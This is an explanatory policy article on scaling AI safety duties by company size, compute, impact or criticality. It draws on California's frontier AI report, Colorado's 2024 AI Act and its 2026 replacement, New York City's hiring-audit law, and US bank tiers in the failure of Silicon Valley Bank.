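# AI safety obligations scaled by company size or by criticality and dependence

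## What the different thresholds measure

AI safety obligations are legal duties meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from harming people. They may require a company to test a system before release, document how it works, make sure that a person can overrule it, or report accidents to a public authority. Lawmakers rarely impose all of these duties on everyone who builds or uses AI. Instead, they set a threshold, and companies that meet it have more duties than the rest.

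Some thresholds measure size by the number of employees, annual revenue, or the amount of computation used to train a model. Others measure criticality, which is how serious the harm would be if the function a system supports failed, or dependency, which is how many people or organisations rely on a system or supplier and how hard it would be for them to do without it. The two kinds of threshold can cover very different companies, since a dozen programmers can run software that a whole region's hospitals need.

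### Why duties vary, and who can carry them

The general principle is proportionality: a legal burden should match the risk it addresses. Thirty governments, including the United States, agreed to consider a proportionate approach to AI when they signed the Bletchley Declaration at a 2023 summit in Britain. The principle matters in practice because complying with legal obligations takes money and staff.

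Much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed. A risk assessment that takes a lawyer and an engineer a month costs about the same in a company of 20 people as in one of 20,000. The OECD's *Regulating in a fast changing and complex world* lists such fixed costs, which burden new and small firms most, among the suspected causes of slowing productivity. A survey in the Australian Treasury's *Regulation and small business* finds that uniform rules cost small businesses more relative to their size, and that lighter tiers of rules for them can raise regulation's net benefit to society.

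Trebbi and Zhang's *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* uses data on occupations and their tasks to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill spent on compliance work. That share peaks at firms of around 500 employees, where it is about 47% higher than at the smallest firms and, according to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*, 18% higher than at large ones. Fixed costs help explain why the share falls from medium to large firms. The researchers also point to tiered rules and uneven enforcement, which would fit the low share at the smallest firms, many of which are already exempt or seldom inspected. If that reading is right, exemptions relieve the smallest firms, and the heaviest relative burden falls on companies that have recently outgrown them.

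Supervisors also have limited resources. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) lists shortages of money and skills among the obstacles to monitoring AI. An authority that collects reports from every user of AI has less time to read each one.

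Lawmakers must also decide where in the supply chain a duty belongs. A developer trains an AI model. A supplier, known in financial rules as a "third party", provides technology, including AI, to other organisations. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work or services. One company can be all three, as when a developer sells access to its model and also uses it to answer its own customers. The chain can be long. For generative AI, the Financial Stability Board distinguishes chip makers, cloud companies, sources of training data, developers of pre-trained models and providers of user-facing applications.

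A developer can test a model before release and change how it behaves. A hospital that deploys the model cannot do either, but its managers know which decisions depend on the output and whether a nurse still checks those decisions. Even a large company will produce little more than paperwork if it is given a duty without the knowledge or control needed to carry it out.

### Four types of threshold

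A threshold is a rule that decides who carries a duty by comparing a measured quantity with a set value. Under the US Fair Labor Standards Act, for example, certain record-keeping duties don't apply to a business with annual gross revenue below $500,000. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which a working group wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request and published in June 2025, sorts possible thresholds for foundation models into four types. A foundation model is a large model, trained on massive amounts of data, that other companies adapt to many uses. The working group found a precedent outside AI for each type of threshold.

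| Type | Quantity, applied to AI | Precedent outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developer-level | A property of the company, such as its number of employees | US workplace rules partly exempt businesses with at most 10 employees from keeping logs of injuries and illnesses |
| Cost-level | Resources spent on building a model, such as computation | US clean-air rules require permits for plants that emit, or could emit, 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year in certain listed categories, such as chemical plants, or 250 tons in all others |
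| Model-level | What a model can do, such as its score on tests of finding software vulnerabilities | US product rules limit lead to 100 parts per million in the accessible parts of children's products |
| Impact-level | How widely people use a model, such as its number of commercial users | EU rules put extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |

A size threshold, which measures a developer's headcount, revenue or assets, is a developer-level threshold. A compute threshold is a cost-level threshold. It measures the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and lawmakers have set it at values such as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶.

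The working group's main advice is to choose a threshold that suits the purpose of the rule. Lawmakers who want to shelter start-ups can reasonably exempt companies by headcount or revenue. If they fear that criminals will misuse a model's abilities, they should look at how it performs on tests of those abilities. If they worry about large-scale disruption after many organisations have adopted a model, the natural measure is its impact, which depends on the type of use as well as the number of users. User counts understate how deeply a model affects people when it helps decide who gets a job or a home.

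The working group calls generic measures of company size "generally undesirable" as thresholds for foundation models, for two reasons. The first is under-inclusion, where a threshold misses an organisation that poses the risk in question. Small organisations can build hugely influential models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had just shown, and even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could count as relatively small by headcount. The second is over-inclusion, where a threshold burdens an organisation that does not pose the risk. For example, it may cover an enormous company in another industry that is only trying out AI.

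Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue instead, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, that statutes on frontier AI (the most capable models) should target large AI developers rather than particular models or their uses. The disagreement is smaller than it first appears, because a rule for large *AI developers* already excludes the big retailer with a chatbot and so avoids over-inclusion. Whether it also avoids under-inclusion depends on how lawmakers define "large", since a developer with few employees may still spend a great deal on AI. But a rule limited to developers of frontier models would leave small deployers in sensitive services to some other law.

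The working group considers training compute useful as an inexpensive first filter but unsafe as the only criterion. Training compute does not measure how a developer distributes a model or who adopts it. Models for text, images and video need very different amounts of compute, and better algorithms keep lowering the amount needed for a given ability. Developers have also moved part of the computation from training to when the model answers a question, and a training threshold does not count that part.

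### When the number is known, and who can check it

A quantity may suit a rule's purpose and still be of little use to a regulator, so the working group adds three practical tests: when the quantity becomes known, how easily it can be measured, and whether outsiders can verify it.

A compute threshold can be applied earliest, because a developer can estimate compute while budgeting for a training run. Developers can test for dangerous abilities only once the model exists, and impact becomes visible only after people start using it. This timing limits the duties each threshold can trigger. For example, a company that learns from its user numbers that a law applies to it cannot change how it gathered the training data a year earlier.

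How easy a threshold is to measure depends partly on whether people agree about what to count. Payroll records give a headcount, and there are fairly authoritative methods for counting FLOP. Users are harder to count because monthly visitors, paying accounts, and patients whose doctor consulted a model are all defensible measures, and they can differ by orders of magnitude. A rule may go unenforced while companies and regulators argue over the method.

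Outside verification matters because a company that alone decides whether a rule applies to it may decide that it does not, as the working group says happened with an earlier AI rule in New York. Other laboratories may be able to rerun a test of a model's abilities. Compute is harder to confirm without access to data centre records, and companies publish little about it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose about their main models. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute used in the final training run. The developers whose models probably used the most compute, according to outside estimates, were the most secretive about it. A regulator with the power to demand records would not have to rely, as these researchers did, on what companies chose to reveal.

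Impact is the weakest on all three tests, and the working group concedes that developers may not have the data. This is especially likely with open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download and run without telling the developer. The transparency scores partly support this. On average, the 13 developers earned 25% of the available points for data on usage and 29% for impact, and none gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model. Some of this is because developers choose not to disclose what they know, but IBM and Writer, which scored far above the average on both, reported that they lack information from deployers about how intensively their customers use the models and for what purposes.

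Lawmakers need to know whether developers are withholding figures or don't have them. The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which also covers 13 organisations, describes uneven progress in publishing evidence of impact while developers increasingly share information privately. A regulator could apply a user threshold using private reports alone. If the developer never had the figures, someone has to collect them from suppliers and deployers.

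### Criticality, dependency and substitutability

An impact threshold is meant to capture both how many people rely on a system and how critical it is, and even a perfect count of users would leave out the second. Suppose a program sets the chlorine dose at a town's only water plant. It has a single user, but it is critical because an error could poison the town. A tool that suggests captions for holiday photographs might have 50 million users and still not be critical, because people could write their own captions if it stopped working.

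Dependency combines how many users rely on a system with how hard it is for them to do without it. That difficulty depends largely on substitutability, which is how quickly and cheaply users could switch to another supplier or to manual work. For example, two clinics may use the same software to sort incoming patients, but only one still has nurses trained to do it by hand. If the software fails, that clinic's work is disrupted for a morning, while the other may have to turn patients away.

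Financial regulators have partly turned these ideas into indicators. The Financial Stability Board calls an AI service critical if its failure could significantly impair a financial institution's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal obligations. Criticality in this sense varies by firm and over time. Supervisors can look for it in firms' registers of critical services. Suggested evidence on substitutability includes the number of competing providers and estimates of the cost and time of switching. The Board also tracks concentration, the reliance of many institutions on one or a few providers.

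The Board treats an easily replaced service as potentially less critical. For safety rules, it seems better to assess criticality and ease of replacement separately. Sorting emergency patients is critical no matter how many suppliers offer software for it. A ready substitute shortens how long patients are at risk if the software fails, but only if someone notices the failure.

So far these indicators are mostly proposals. In the Board's survey, a few authorities appeared to focus on the criticality of AI services, generally relying on firms' own assessments, and there was little evidence that any had examined substitutability in depth. Criticality is not directly recorded as a figure, so authorities often rely on judgement instead. One form of judgement is designation, in which an authority names a particular company as subject to extra duties. Another is a materiality rating, in which a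 firm or its supervisor rates how much one AI system matters to the firm, its customers or its sector.

### What happens at the line

Another weakness of numerical thresholds is the cliff effect. Risk mostly rises gradually, but duties increase suddenly at a threshold, which gives companies a reason to stay just below it.

French labour law supplies unusually clear evidence. A firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, send the labour ministry detailed information on its staff, and meet several other requirements. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2012, revised 2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found that far fewer French manufacturers had exactly 50 employees than had 49. Their model explains why. A manager of ability α with n employees produces αf(n) and pays each employee a wage w. Above 49 employees,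 the regulations in effect multiply the wage bill by τ and add a fixed cost F. A firm that would otherwise grow prefers to stay at 49 as long as

αf(49) − 49w ≥ αf(n) − τwn − F, for every n above 49.

The most productive firms still grow past 50 employees, because they gain more from growing than the extra duties cost them. Using data from 1995 to 2007, the economists estimated that the duties are equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the French economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. These GDP estimates depend heavily on the model, but the gap at 50 employees is visible in the raw counts.

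The French percentages shouldn't be applied to AI, but AI developers have the same incentive to stay below a threshold. A developer chooses its training compute about as freely as a manufacturer chooses whether to hire a fiftieth employee, and can stop a training run just short of the limit. User numbers are probably harder to hold down, since few companies turn customers away to avoid paperwork, though they may well choose a counting method that gives a lower figure.

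Five invented companies will serve to compare the thresholds in real laws:

- **Company A** has 12 employees and $4 million in revenue, and sets ambulance priorities for 40 hospitals with an open-weight model trained on 3×10²⁴ FLOP.
- **Company B** is a retailer with 80,000 staff that runs a chatbot to answer questions about its products.
- **Company C** is a 60-person supplier of tenant-screening software to 6,000 small landlords.
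- **Company D** is an AI developer with $20 billion in revenue, and thousands of banks and hospitals use its model, trained on 10²⁷ FLOP.
- **Company E** has 100 employees and runs a companion app, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner, with 15 million users.

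## Colorado's exemption for small deployers

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), usually called the Colorado AI Act, combined a criticality test with a size threshold. It selected AI systems by the decisions they affect and excused many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the most laborious duties. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes it as the first US law with broad obligations for both developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI.

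The legislature replaced the Act in May 2026, before it took effect, and removed the exemption along with the duties it had eased. In the two years before that, legislators considered thresholds from 15 to 500 employees, but none addressed the case where thousands of small deployers share one system.

### What the 2024 Act required

Under the Act, a high-risk system is one that makes a consequential decision about a Colorado resident or is a substantial factor in making one. A decision is consequential if it materially affects whether, or on what terms, a person gets education, work, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. The system's output is a substantial factor if it assists the decision and could change the outcome. A landlord who checks a system's score before choosing a tenant is therefore using a high-risk system, even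 though the landlord makes the choice. Company B's chatbot, which only answers questions about products, would have faced almost none of the Act's requirements as long as a use policy barred harmful and discriminatory content.

The Act mainly addressed algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of their race, age, disability or another protected trait. It dealt much less with systems that break down or serve everyone equally badly.

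Every deployer of a high-risk system had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. It also had to tell people beforehand that the system would play a part in a decision about them. Anyone who received an adverse decision was entitled to the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. A deployer that discovered discrimination had 90 days to notify the state attorney general.

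Three further duties took more work:

- **A risk management programme.** The deployer had to set out who would look for discrimination and how, and keep the programme up to date. It had to be reasonable in light of a recognised standard, such as the AI framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and of the deployer's size.
- **An impact assessment.** At least once a year, and within 90 days of any substantial modification, the deployer or a contractor had to write down the system's purpose, data, known limits, discrimination risks and safeguards. The deployer also had to review each system annually for actual discrimination.
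- **A public statement.** The deployer's website had to list the types of high-risk system in use and explain how the deployer managed their risks.

A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees (two half-time workers count as one) could skip all three duties if it did not train the system on its own data and kept to the uses the developer had disclosed. To qualify, it also had to make available to consumers any comparable impact assessment that the developer had completed and provided.

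These conditions make the exemption more sensible than one based on headcount alone. A small firm that uses a product as sold has little to add to what the developer already knows. A firm that retrains the product on its own past decisions may introduce a bias that the developer never tested for, and the Act gave such a firm the full set of duties whatever its size. But the conditions had to hold for as long as the firm used the system, so hiring a fiftieth employee would have triggered all three duties at once. French manufacturers bunch just below the same headcount, although a Colorado employer could also have avoided the duties by dropping the software.

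### The dispute over the number

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act "with reservations" after technology leaders warned that entrepreneurs would start or grow AI firms in other states, according to The Sum & Substance's *Polis signs final bills in substantial portfolio of technology regulations* (2024). A task force of business and consumer representatives then looked for compromises but found few. Senator Robert Rodriguez, the Act's sponsor, introduced a revision with about a week left in the 2025 session.

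The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-318* (2025) would have raised the exemption threshold to 500 employees worldwide from January 2027, then lowered it to 250 in April 2028 and 100 in April 2029. It would also have freed deployers below the threshold from having to offer corrections or appeals. A separate schedule for tools used to recruit outside candidates would have begun by exempting employers of any size and ended in 2030 by exempting only those with fewer than 15 employees. Neither schedule depended on how many people a deployer's decisions affect.

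The bill would have fixed one weakness of the 2024 text, which didn't mention corporate groups. If another company in the same integrated group supplied or paid for the system, the deployer would have had to count the whole group's staff. This would have stopped a large corporation from qualifying as small by deploying its software through a subsidiary with 40 employees.

A rival bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning artificial intelligence systems*, went much further. It would have exempted any business with fewer than 250 employees or less than $5 million in annual revenue from the whole law. Because either test was enough, a 30-person firm with $200 million in revenue would have been exempt. The exemption also covered developers, so Companies A, C and E would all have been exempt. The bill would also have removed housing decisions from the law, keeping only decisions about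 employment and public safety.

In 2025, The Colorado Sun reported small companies' objections that they would face the same notice and explanation requirements as large ones, and that they could be liable for decisions made with software someone else had built. Chris Erickson, a venture capital investor in Denver, said the revision brought a few years' relief but would still leave "companies of a pretty small size" with much to implement. Bryan Leach, who runs the Denver technology company Ibotta, said it would raise costs for small businesses and hurt Colorado's ability to create jobs. Leach had earlier joined some 200 technology executives in criticising the original Act. Leach thought its disclosure rules made it harder for young companies to raise capital.

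None of them gave a figure for the cost. Their argument is still plausible, because an impact assessment is largely a fixed cost. Trebbi and Zhang found the relative burden of regulation heaviest at about 500 employees, which gives some support even for a threshold that high. But their data cover regulation in general, and nobody seems to have measured what Colorado's duties would cost a firm of 20, 100 or 500 people.

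Consumer advocates thought the revision already conceded too much. Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology told The Colorado Sun that industry had gotten nearly all the changes it wanted, while public interest groups had gotten only a fraction of theirs. The talks failed. In a special session that August, lawmakers settled for delaying the Act's start from February 1 to June 30, 2026, according to a later update to *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (Werner, 2024).

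### The 2026 rewrite

Polis then convened a working group, and Rodriguez put most of its proposals into a new bill. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the bill passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14, 2026. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), or SB 189, applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) cautioned in May that a pending lawsuit by the AI developer xAI could delay that date.

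SB 189 covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision, including one about leasing a home. It has no headcount threshold.

| Duty of a deployer | 2024 Act, full duties | 2024 Act, exempt small deployers | SB 189, any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care against discrimination | Yes | Yes | No |
| Run a risk management programme | Yes | No | No |
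| Complete impact assessments | Yes | No | No |
| Publish a statement on systems in use | Yes | No | No |
| Give notice before a decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explain an adverse decision | Yes | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Let people correct wrong data | Yes | Yes | Yes, after an adverse decision |
| Offer human review | If technically feasible | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
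| Report discovered discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keep compliance records for three years | For impact assessments | No | Yes |

Rice's *SB 189*, a comparison of the two laws for the Future of Privacy Forum, lists the small-deployer exemption among the provisions that the rewrite removes but gives no reason. The table suggests that the exemption was removed because it had become unnecessary, since the three duties it covered no longer apply to any deployer. The legislature reduced large deployers' obligations to roughly the level that small ones already had, and then lowered that level for both, rather than deciding that small deployers should carry more of the burden.

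A deployer's size may still matter under the law's wording on human review. A landlord with two flats might argue that such review is commercially unreasonable, but a bank can hardly say that about having an employee reconsider a refused loan. The attorney general must write rules on this part of the law, and those rules could settle how much size matters.

SB 189 also has sector exemptions that apply regardless of headcount. Except in employment decisions, most of the law does not apply to health providers covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, or to companies that serve them as "business associates". Company A supplies hospitals, so it would probably qualify for this exemption.

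### Many small users of one system

Suppose that each of Company C's 6,000 landlords employs far fewer than 50 people and screens 40 applicants a year. Together they make 240,000 decisions a year with the same tool, more than many large banks or employers make with theirs. Under the 2024 Act, none of these landlords would have needed an impact assessment.

The landlords probably wouldn't notice a problem, either. Suppose a fifth of applicants belong to an ethnic minority, and the tool approves 50% of them but 60% of equally reliable applicants from other groups. A landlord with eight minority applicants sees about four approved, instead of the 4.8 that equal treatment would give. The difference is less than one person and could easily be chance. Only someone with the combined records of all 6,000 landlords can see that the tool approves 24,000 minority applicants a year instead of 28,800,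 and that 4,800 people wrongly lose the chance to rent a home.

An obvious reply is that the supplier should have the duty, because Company C could write one good assessment, while 6,000 landlords would write nearly identical ones, most of them bad. The 2024 Act placed substantial duties on developers and gave them no size exemption, so Company C would have had the same duties with six employees as with 60. It would have had to take reasonable care against discrimination and tell deployers what data the tool was trained on, what its limits were, and how Company C had evaluated it before sale. If its own testing or a credible report from a deployer showed that the tool had discriminated, Company C would have had 90 days to warn the attorney general and every known deployer.

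Even so, the Act did not require anyone to complete an impact assessment for a tool whose customers were all small. A developer had to supply the information that a deployer needed for an assessment, but did not have to complete one itself. An exempt landlord had to pass on the developer's assessment only if there was one. The duty of reasonable care might have led Company C to monitor its results anyway, and a court or the attorney general would have had to decide how closely.

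Senate Bill 25-318 would have removed the developer's duty of care, but it contained the only threshold in these texts that measured reliance on a single system. Developers less than five years old, with revenue under $5 million and less than $10 million from investors, could have skipped some documentation only if deployers used their systems for no more than 10,000 consequential decisions a year. That limit would have fallen to 5,000 and then 2,500. Company C's tool is used for 240,000 decisions a year, far above all three limits. A separate clause might still have exempted Company C, because it covered developers of scores that count as consumer reports under federal credit-reporting law, which can include tenant-screening scores.

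The reply is much weaker under SB 189. A developer must describe the tool's intended uses, training data and known limitations, give instructions for monitoring and human review, announce material updates and keep records. The text doesn't require it to test for discrimination or to report any that it finds to the attorney general. It has to disclose only the risks it knows about, so a developer that doesn't look for risks has few to disclose.

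An applicant can still sue Company C under existing anti-discrimination law if the tool materially influences an unlawful decision while a landlord uses it as intended. A court will then divide the fault between Company C and the landlord, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. This liability applies to companies of any size, so it gives Company C a financial reason to test its tool. But somebody has to bring the case, and a rejected applicant sees only their own rejection. SB 189 helps a little by letting the applicant ask for the names of the tool and its developer, which a lawyer or journalist could use to connect rejections by many landlords.

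### When companies decide whether a rule covers them

Both Colorado laws leave the first judgement to the company. Payroll records can show how many people a company employs, but only the deployer knows at first whether it kept to the system's intended uses or how much a score influenced a decision. New York City has tried a rule that depends on this kind of judgement.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it every year for race and gender bias, publish the results and notify applicants. The auditor computes an impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects people in one group divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human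 discretion. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that employers decide for themselves whether their tool meets this test.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found 18 published audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, or about 5% and 3% of the sample. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because an outsider can't tell whether an employer without an audit doesn't use such a tool, uses one but has decided that the law doesn't cover it, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should consider carefully how much discretion to give the companies they regulate. More audits appeared later, but Gerchick and colleagues (2025) could find only 44 public reports by early November 2024.

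A later state audit showed that the city also had trouble telling these employers apart. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. The city had received only two complaints in two years, but applicants who don't know that software screened them have no reason to complain. City staff also correctly routed just three of the auditors' 12 test calls. The Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, says that officials struggled most when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor published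 an audit.

Colorado could run into the same difficulty. A landlord who glances at Company C's score and then "goes with instinct" may conclude that the score was too minor a factor for SB 189 to apply, and never tell the applicant about it. The attorney general may adopt presumptions and objective indicators to limit that discretion, and can seek penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for this work in the first year, assuming it would need two-fifths of one additional employee.

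## US bank size thresholds and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Colorado repealed its headcount threshold before it took effect, so nobody can observe how employers would have responded to it. US bank regulators have long scaled duties by size, usually measured by total assets, meaning the loans, securities and cash that a bank holds. Silicon Valley Bank had lighter duties because it was below the top size tiers, yet the government treated its failure in March 2023 as a danger to the whole financial system. Economists have measured what other banks do to stay below a size threshold and what crossing it would cost them.

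### From one line to four categories

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after the global financial crisis. It directed the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, to set stricter standards for banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. According to the Fed's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure in 2023, these standards covered capital, liquidity, stress testing and resolution planning. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, and liquidity is a bank's ability to pay out cash at short notice. A stress test calculates whether a bank would survive a severe shock, and a resolution plan describes how to wind the bank up if it fails. Regulators kept the strictest capital and liquidity rules for groups with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. A separate threshold of $10 billion in assets triggered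 annual stress tests.

Any size threshold is hard to defend. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation* (2017) notes that each bank is only slightly larger than the next, so there is no size at which banks clearly become dangerous to the system. Regulators also score the largest global banks on measures that include their connections to other institutions, but those scores show no obvious cut-off either.

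In 2018 Congress raised the threshold from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion and let the Fed decide whether to apply the stricter standards to groups with between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Fed used that discretion in 2019, when it created four categories. Category I is for global systemically important banks. Other groups enter Category II at $700 billion, Category III at $250 billion and Category IV at $100 billion.

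The Fed added four risk indicators to these size thresholds: cross-border activity, assets outside banking, off-balance-sheet commitments, and short-term wholesale funding, which is roughly money from companies and markets that can be withdrawn quickly. One indicator alone can move a banking group up a category. For example, a group with $150 billion in assets belongs in Category III if $75 billion of them are outside its banking business. None of the indicators measures how many clients rely on a bank for daily payments, or how quickly they could move to another.

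### How Silicon Valley Bank grew through the rules

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies, many of them start-ups funded by venture capital. Its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021, according to study notes by the exam-preparation company AnalystPrep. In February 2021, the Fed transferred the bank to the staff who supervise large banks. That year its parent group's average assets over four quarters passed $100 billion, which put the group in Category IV.

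Under the 2010 law, the group would have faced the stricter standards years earlier, when it reached $50 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve's comparison of the two sets of rules shows which duties the 2018 and 2019 changes removed and which they delayed.

| Requirement | Rules before the 2018 law | Rules in force when the bank failed |
|---|---|---|
| Full liquidity coverage ratio | Yes | No |
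| First stress test by the Fed | 2020, then every year | 2024, then every second year |
| Stress tests of capital by the bank itself | Twice a year | None |
| Internal liquidity stress tests | Monthly | Quarterly, from the third quarter of 2022 |
| First capital plan | April 2019 | April 2022 |
| Unrealised losses on securities available for sale reduce capital | Yes | No, if the bank opted out |
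| Resolution plan for the parent group | From July 2019 | None |

Transition periods caused part of the delay. A group that passed $100 billion by September 30 did not have to comply with the stress-test rules until January of the second calendar year afterwards, and the Fed tested Category IV groups only in even-numbered years. A group that passed the threshold by September 30, 2021 therefore came under the rules in January 2023 and would have taken its first test in 2024.

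One of the risk indicators did reflect the danger. In December 2022 the group's short-term wholesale funding passed $50 billion, the level at which even a Category IV group must meet a standard liquidity requirement. But the group would have faced only a reduced version of that requirement, starting in October 2023, seven months after the bank failed.

A transition period is reasonable for a company that grows slowly, because it needs time to hire staff and build systems, but much less so for one that triples in size in two years. AI services can grow even faster. A companion app like Company E's could gain its 15 million users well before a two-year transition ended.

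### The run and the payroll problem

Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its clients' money into long-term securities, whose market value fell when interest rates rose. The Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026) reports that 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured. Federal insurance normally covers $250,000 per depositor, and most of the money was in far larger accounts. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling securities and said it would raise new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. The bank expected withdrawals of over $100 billion more on March 10, when regulators closed it.

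The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* puts withdrawals from Silicon Valley Bank at 25% of deposits on the first day of the run and expected withdrawals at another 62% on the second. Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, lost about 10% of its deposits over 16 days.

For many clients, the urgent problem was paying wages. Start-ups often depend on investors' cash and pay their staff from the account that holds it. If a start-up had $6 million at the bank and owed its employees $400,000 the following Wednesday, insurance would have provided $250,000. Access to the rest of its deposit would have depended on how fast the authorities could sell the bank's assets, and few lenders would advance the missing $150,000 to a company without profits. Some companies without accounts at the bank were also affected. Rippling, which runs payroll for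 other businesses, sent wages through Silicon Valley Bank, so some of its customers' employees were paid late.

With a month's notice, the start-up could have moved its account to any of hundreds of banks, but not over a weekend with its cash frozen. A measure of substitutability that only counted competing suppliers would have rated Silicon Valley Bank as easy to replace.

On Sunday, March 12, the Treasury Secretary invoked an exception for systemic risk, on the recommendation of the Fed and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The FDIC must normally handle a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund the least, which can leave uninsured depositors with losses. The exception let it protect every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which failed that weekend.

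The government thus treated the bank as systemic even though its parent was in the lowest of the four large-bank categories, which looks like under-inclusion. But officials also feared runs on other banks with many uninsured deposits, and that would have been a reason to act even if none of this bank's clients had needed to pay wages.

### Whether the older rules would have helped

Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led a review of the failure. The Federal Reserve (2023) announced the review's four findings that April. The bank's directors and managers failed to manage its risks. Supervisors did not fully appreciate its vulnerabilities as it grew, and they did too little about those they found. Finally, the 2019 categories and a change in supervisory policy had lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive.

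The review's main evidence on the threshold is an estimate of how the bank's parent group would have scored on the full liquidity coverage ratio:

liquidity coverage ratio = high-quality liquid assets ÷ net cash outflow in 30 days of stress

The ratio must be at least 100%. Federal Reserve staff estimated from the group's monthly reports that the group would have fallen below this level at the end of every month from March 2022 to February 2023. The lowest estimate was 73%, in September 2022. In December the ratio would have been about 91%, with a shortfall of roughly $8 billion in liquid assets, and by February the shortfall would have grown to about $14 billion. Under the reduced version of the rule, the group would have passed every month with a ratio of 102% or 103%.

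Meeting the full ratio would not have covered the withdrawals. A $14 billion gap at a ratio of 83% implies assumed outflows of about $80 billion over 30 days, but the bank faced over $140 billion in actual and expected withdrawals in two days. If the rule could have helped, it would have done so earlier, by requiring the group to publish its ratio every quarter and test whether it could turn its liquid assets into cash. The group might also have bought fewer long-term securities. Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the review's judgement that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

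The liquidity estimate also depends on the group's foreign exposure. With $212 billion in assets, the group was below the old $250 billion line for the full ratio, but it would have had to meet the ratio anyway because its foreign exposure had passed $10 billion in 2020. Without that exposure, the older rules would have required only a less stringent version. The Fed lifted that version for most Category IV groups in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*. Judging by its scores on the reduced ratio, the group would probably have met the less stringent version. The Fed's review also concedes that the group might have kept its foreign exposure under $10 billion to avoid the full rule.

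The older capital rule would have made less difference. It would have required the group to count unrealised losses on securities available for sale, cutting its main capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4% at the end of 2022, still well above the 7% the group needed to avoid limits on dividends and bonuses. The older stress-test rules would have put the group through three annual tests by the Fed before 2023 and made it examine its particular weaknesses, but nobody can say whether its managers would have acted on the results.

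### The case against the supervisors

Category IV rules did require the group, from the third quarter of 2022, to run internal liquidity stress tests and hold enough liquid assets to cover the projected cash needs. It failed its own test, and supervisors did not get the problem fixed in time, although no size threshold prevented them from acting.

Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair, had a second inquiry focus on supervision. The consulting firm Starling Advisory Group conducted it, and *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports the first findings, which Bowman presented in September 2026. The inquiry found that staff knew, or should have known, about the bank's vulnerabilities by March 2022, a year before it failed. Examiners thought it personally safer to do nothing than to act and be wrong, and it was unclear who had the authority to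 decide. Bowman said that the 2018 law's instruction to tailor rules to banks had not caused the delays.

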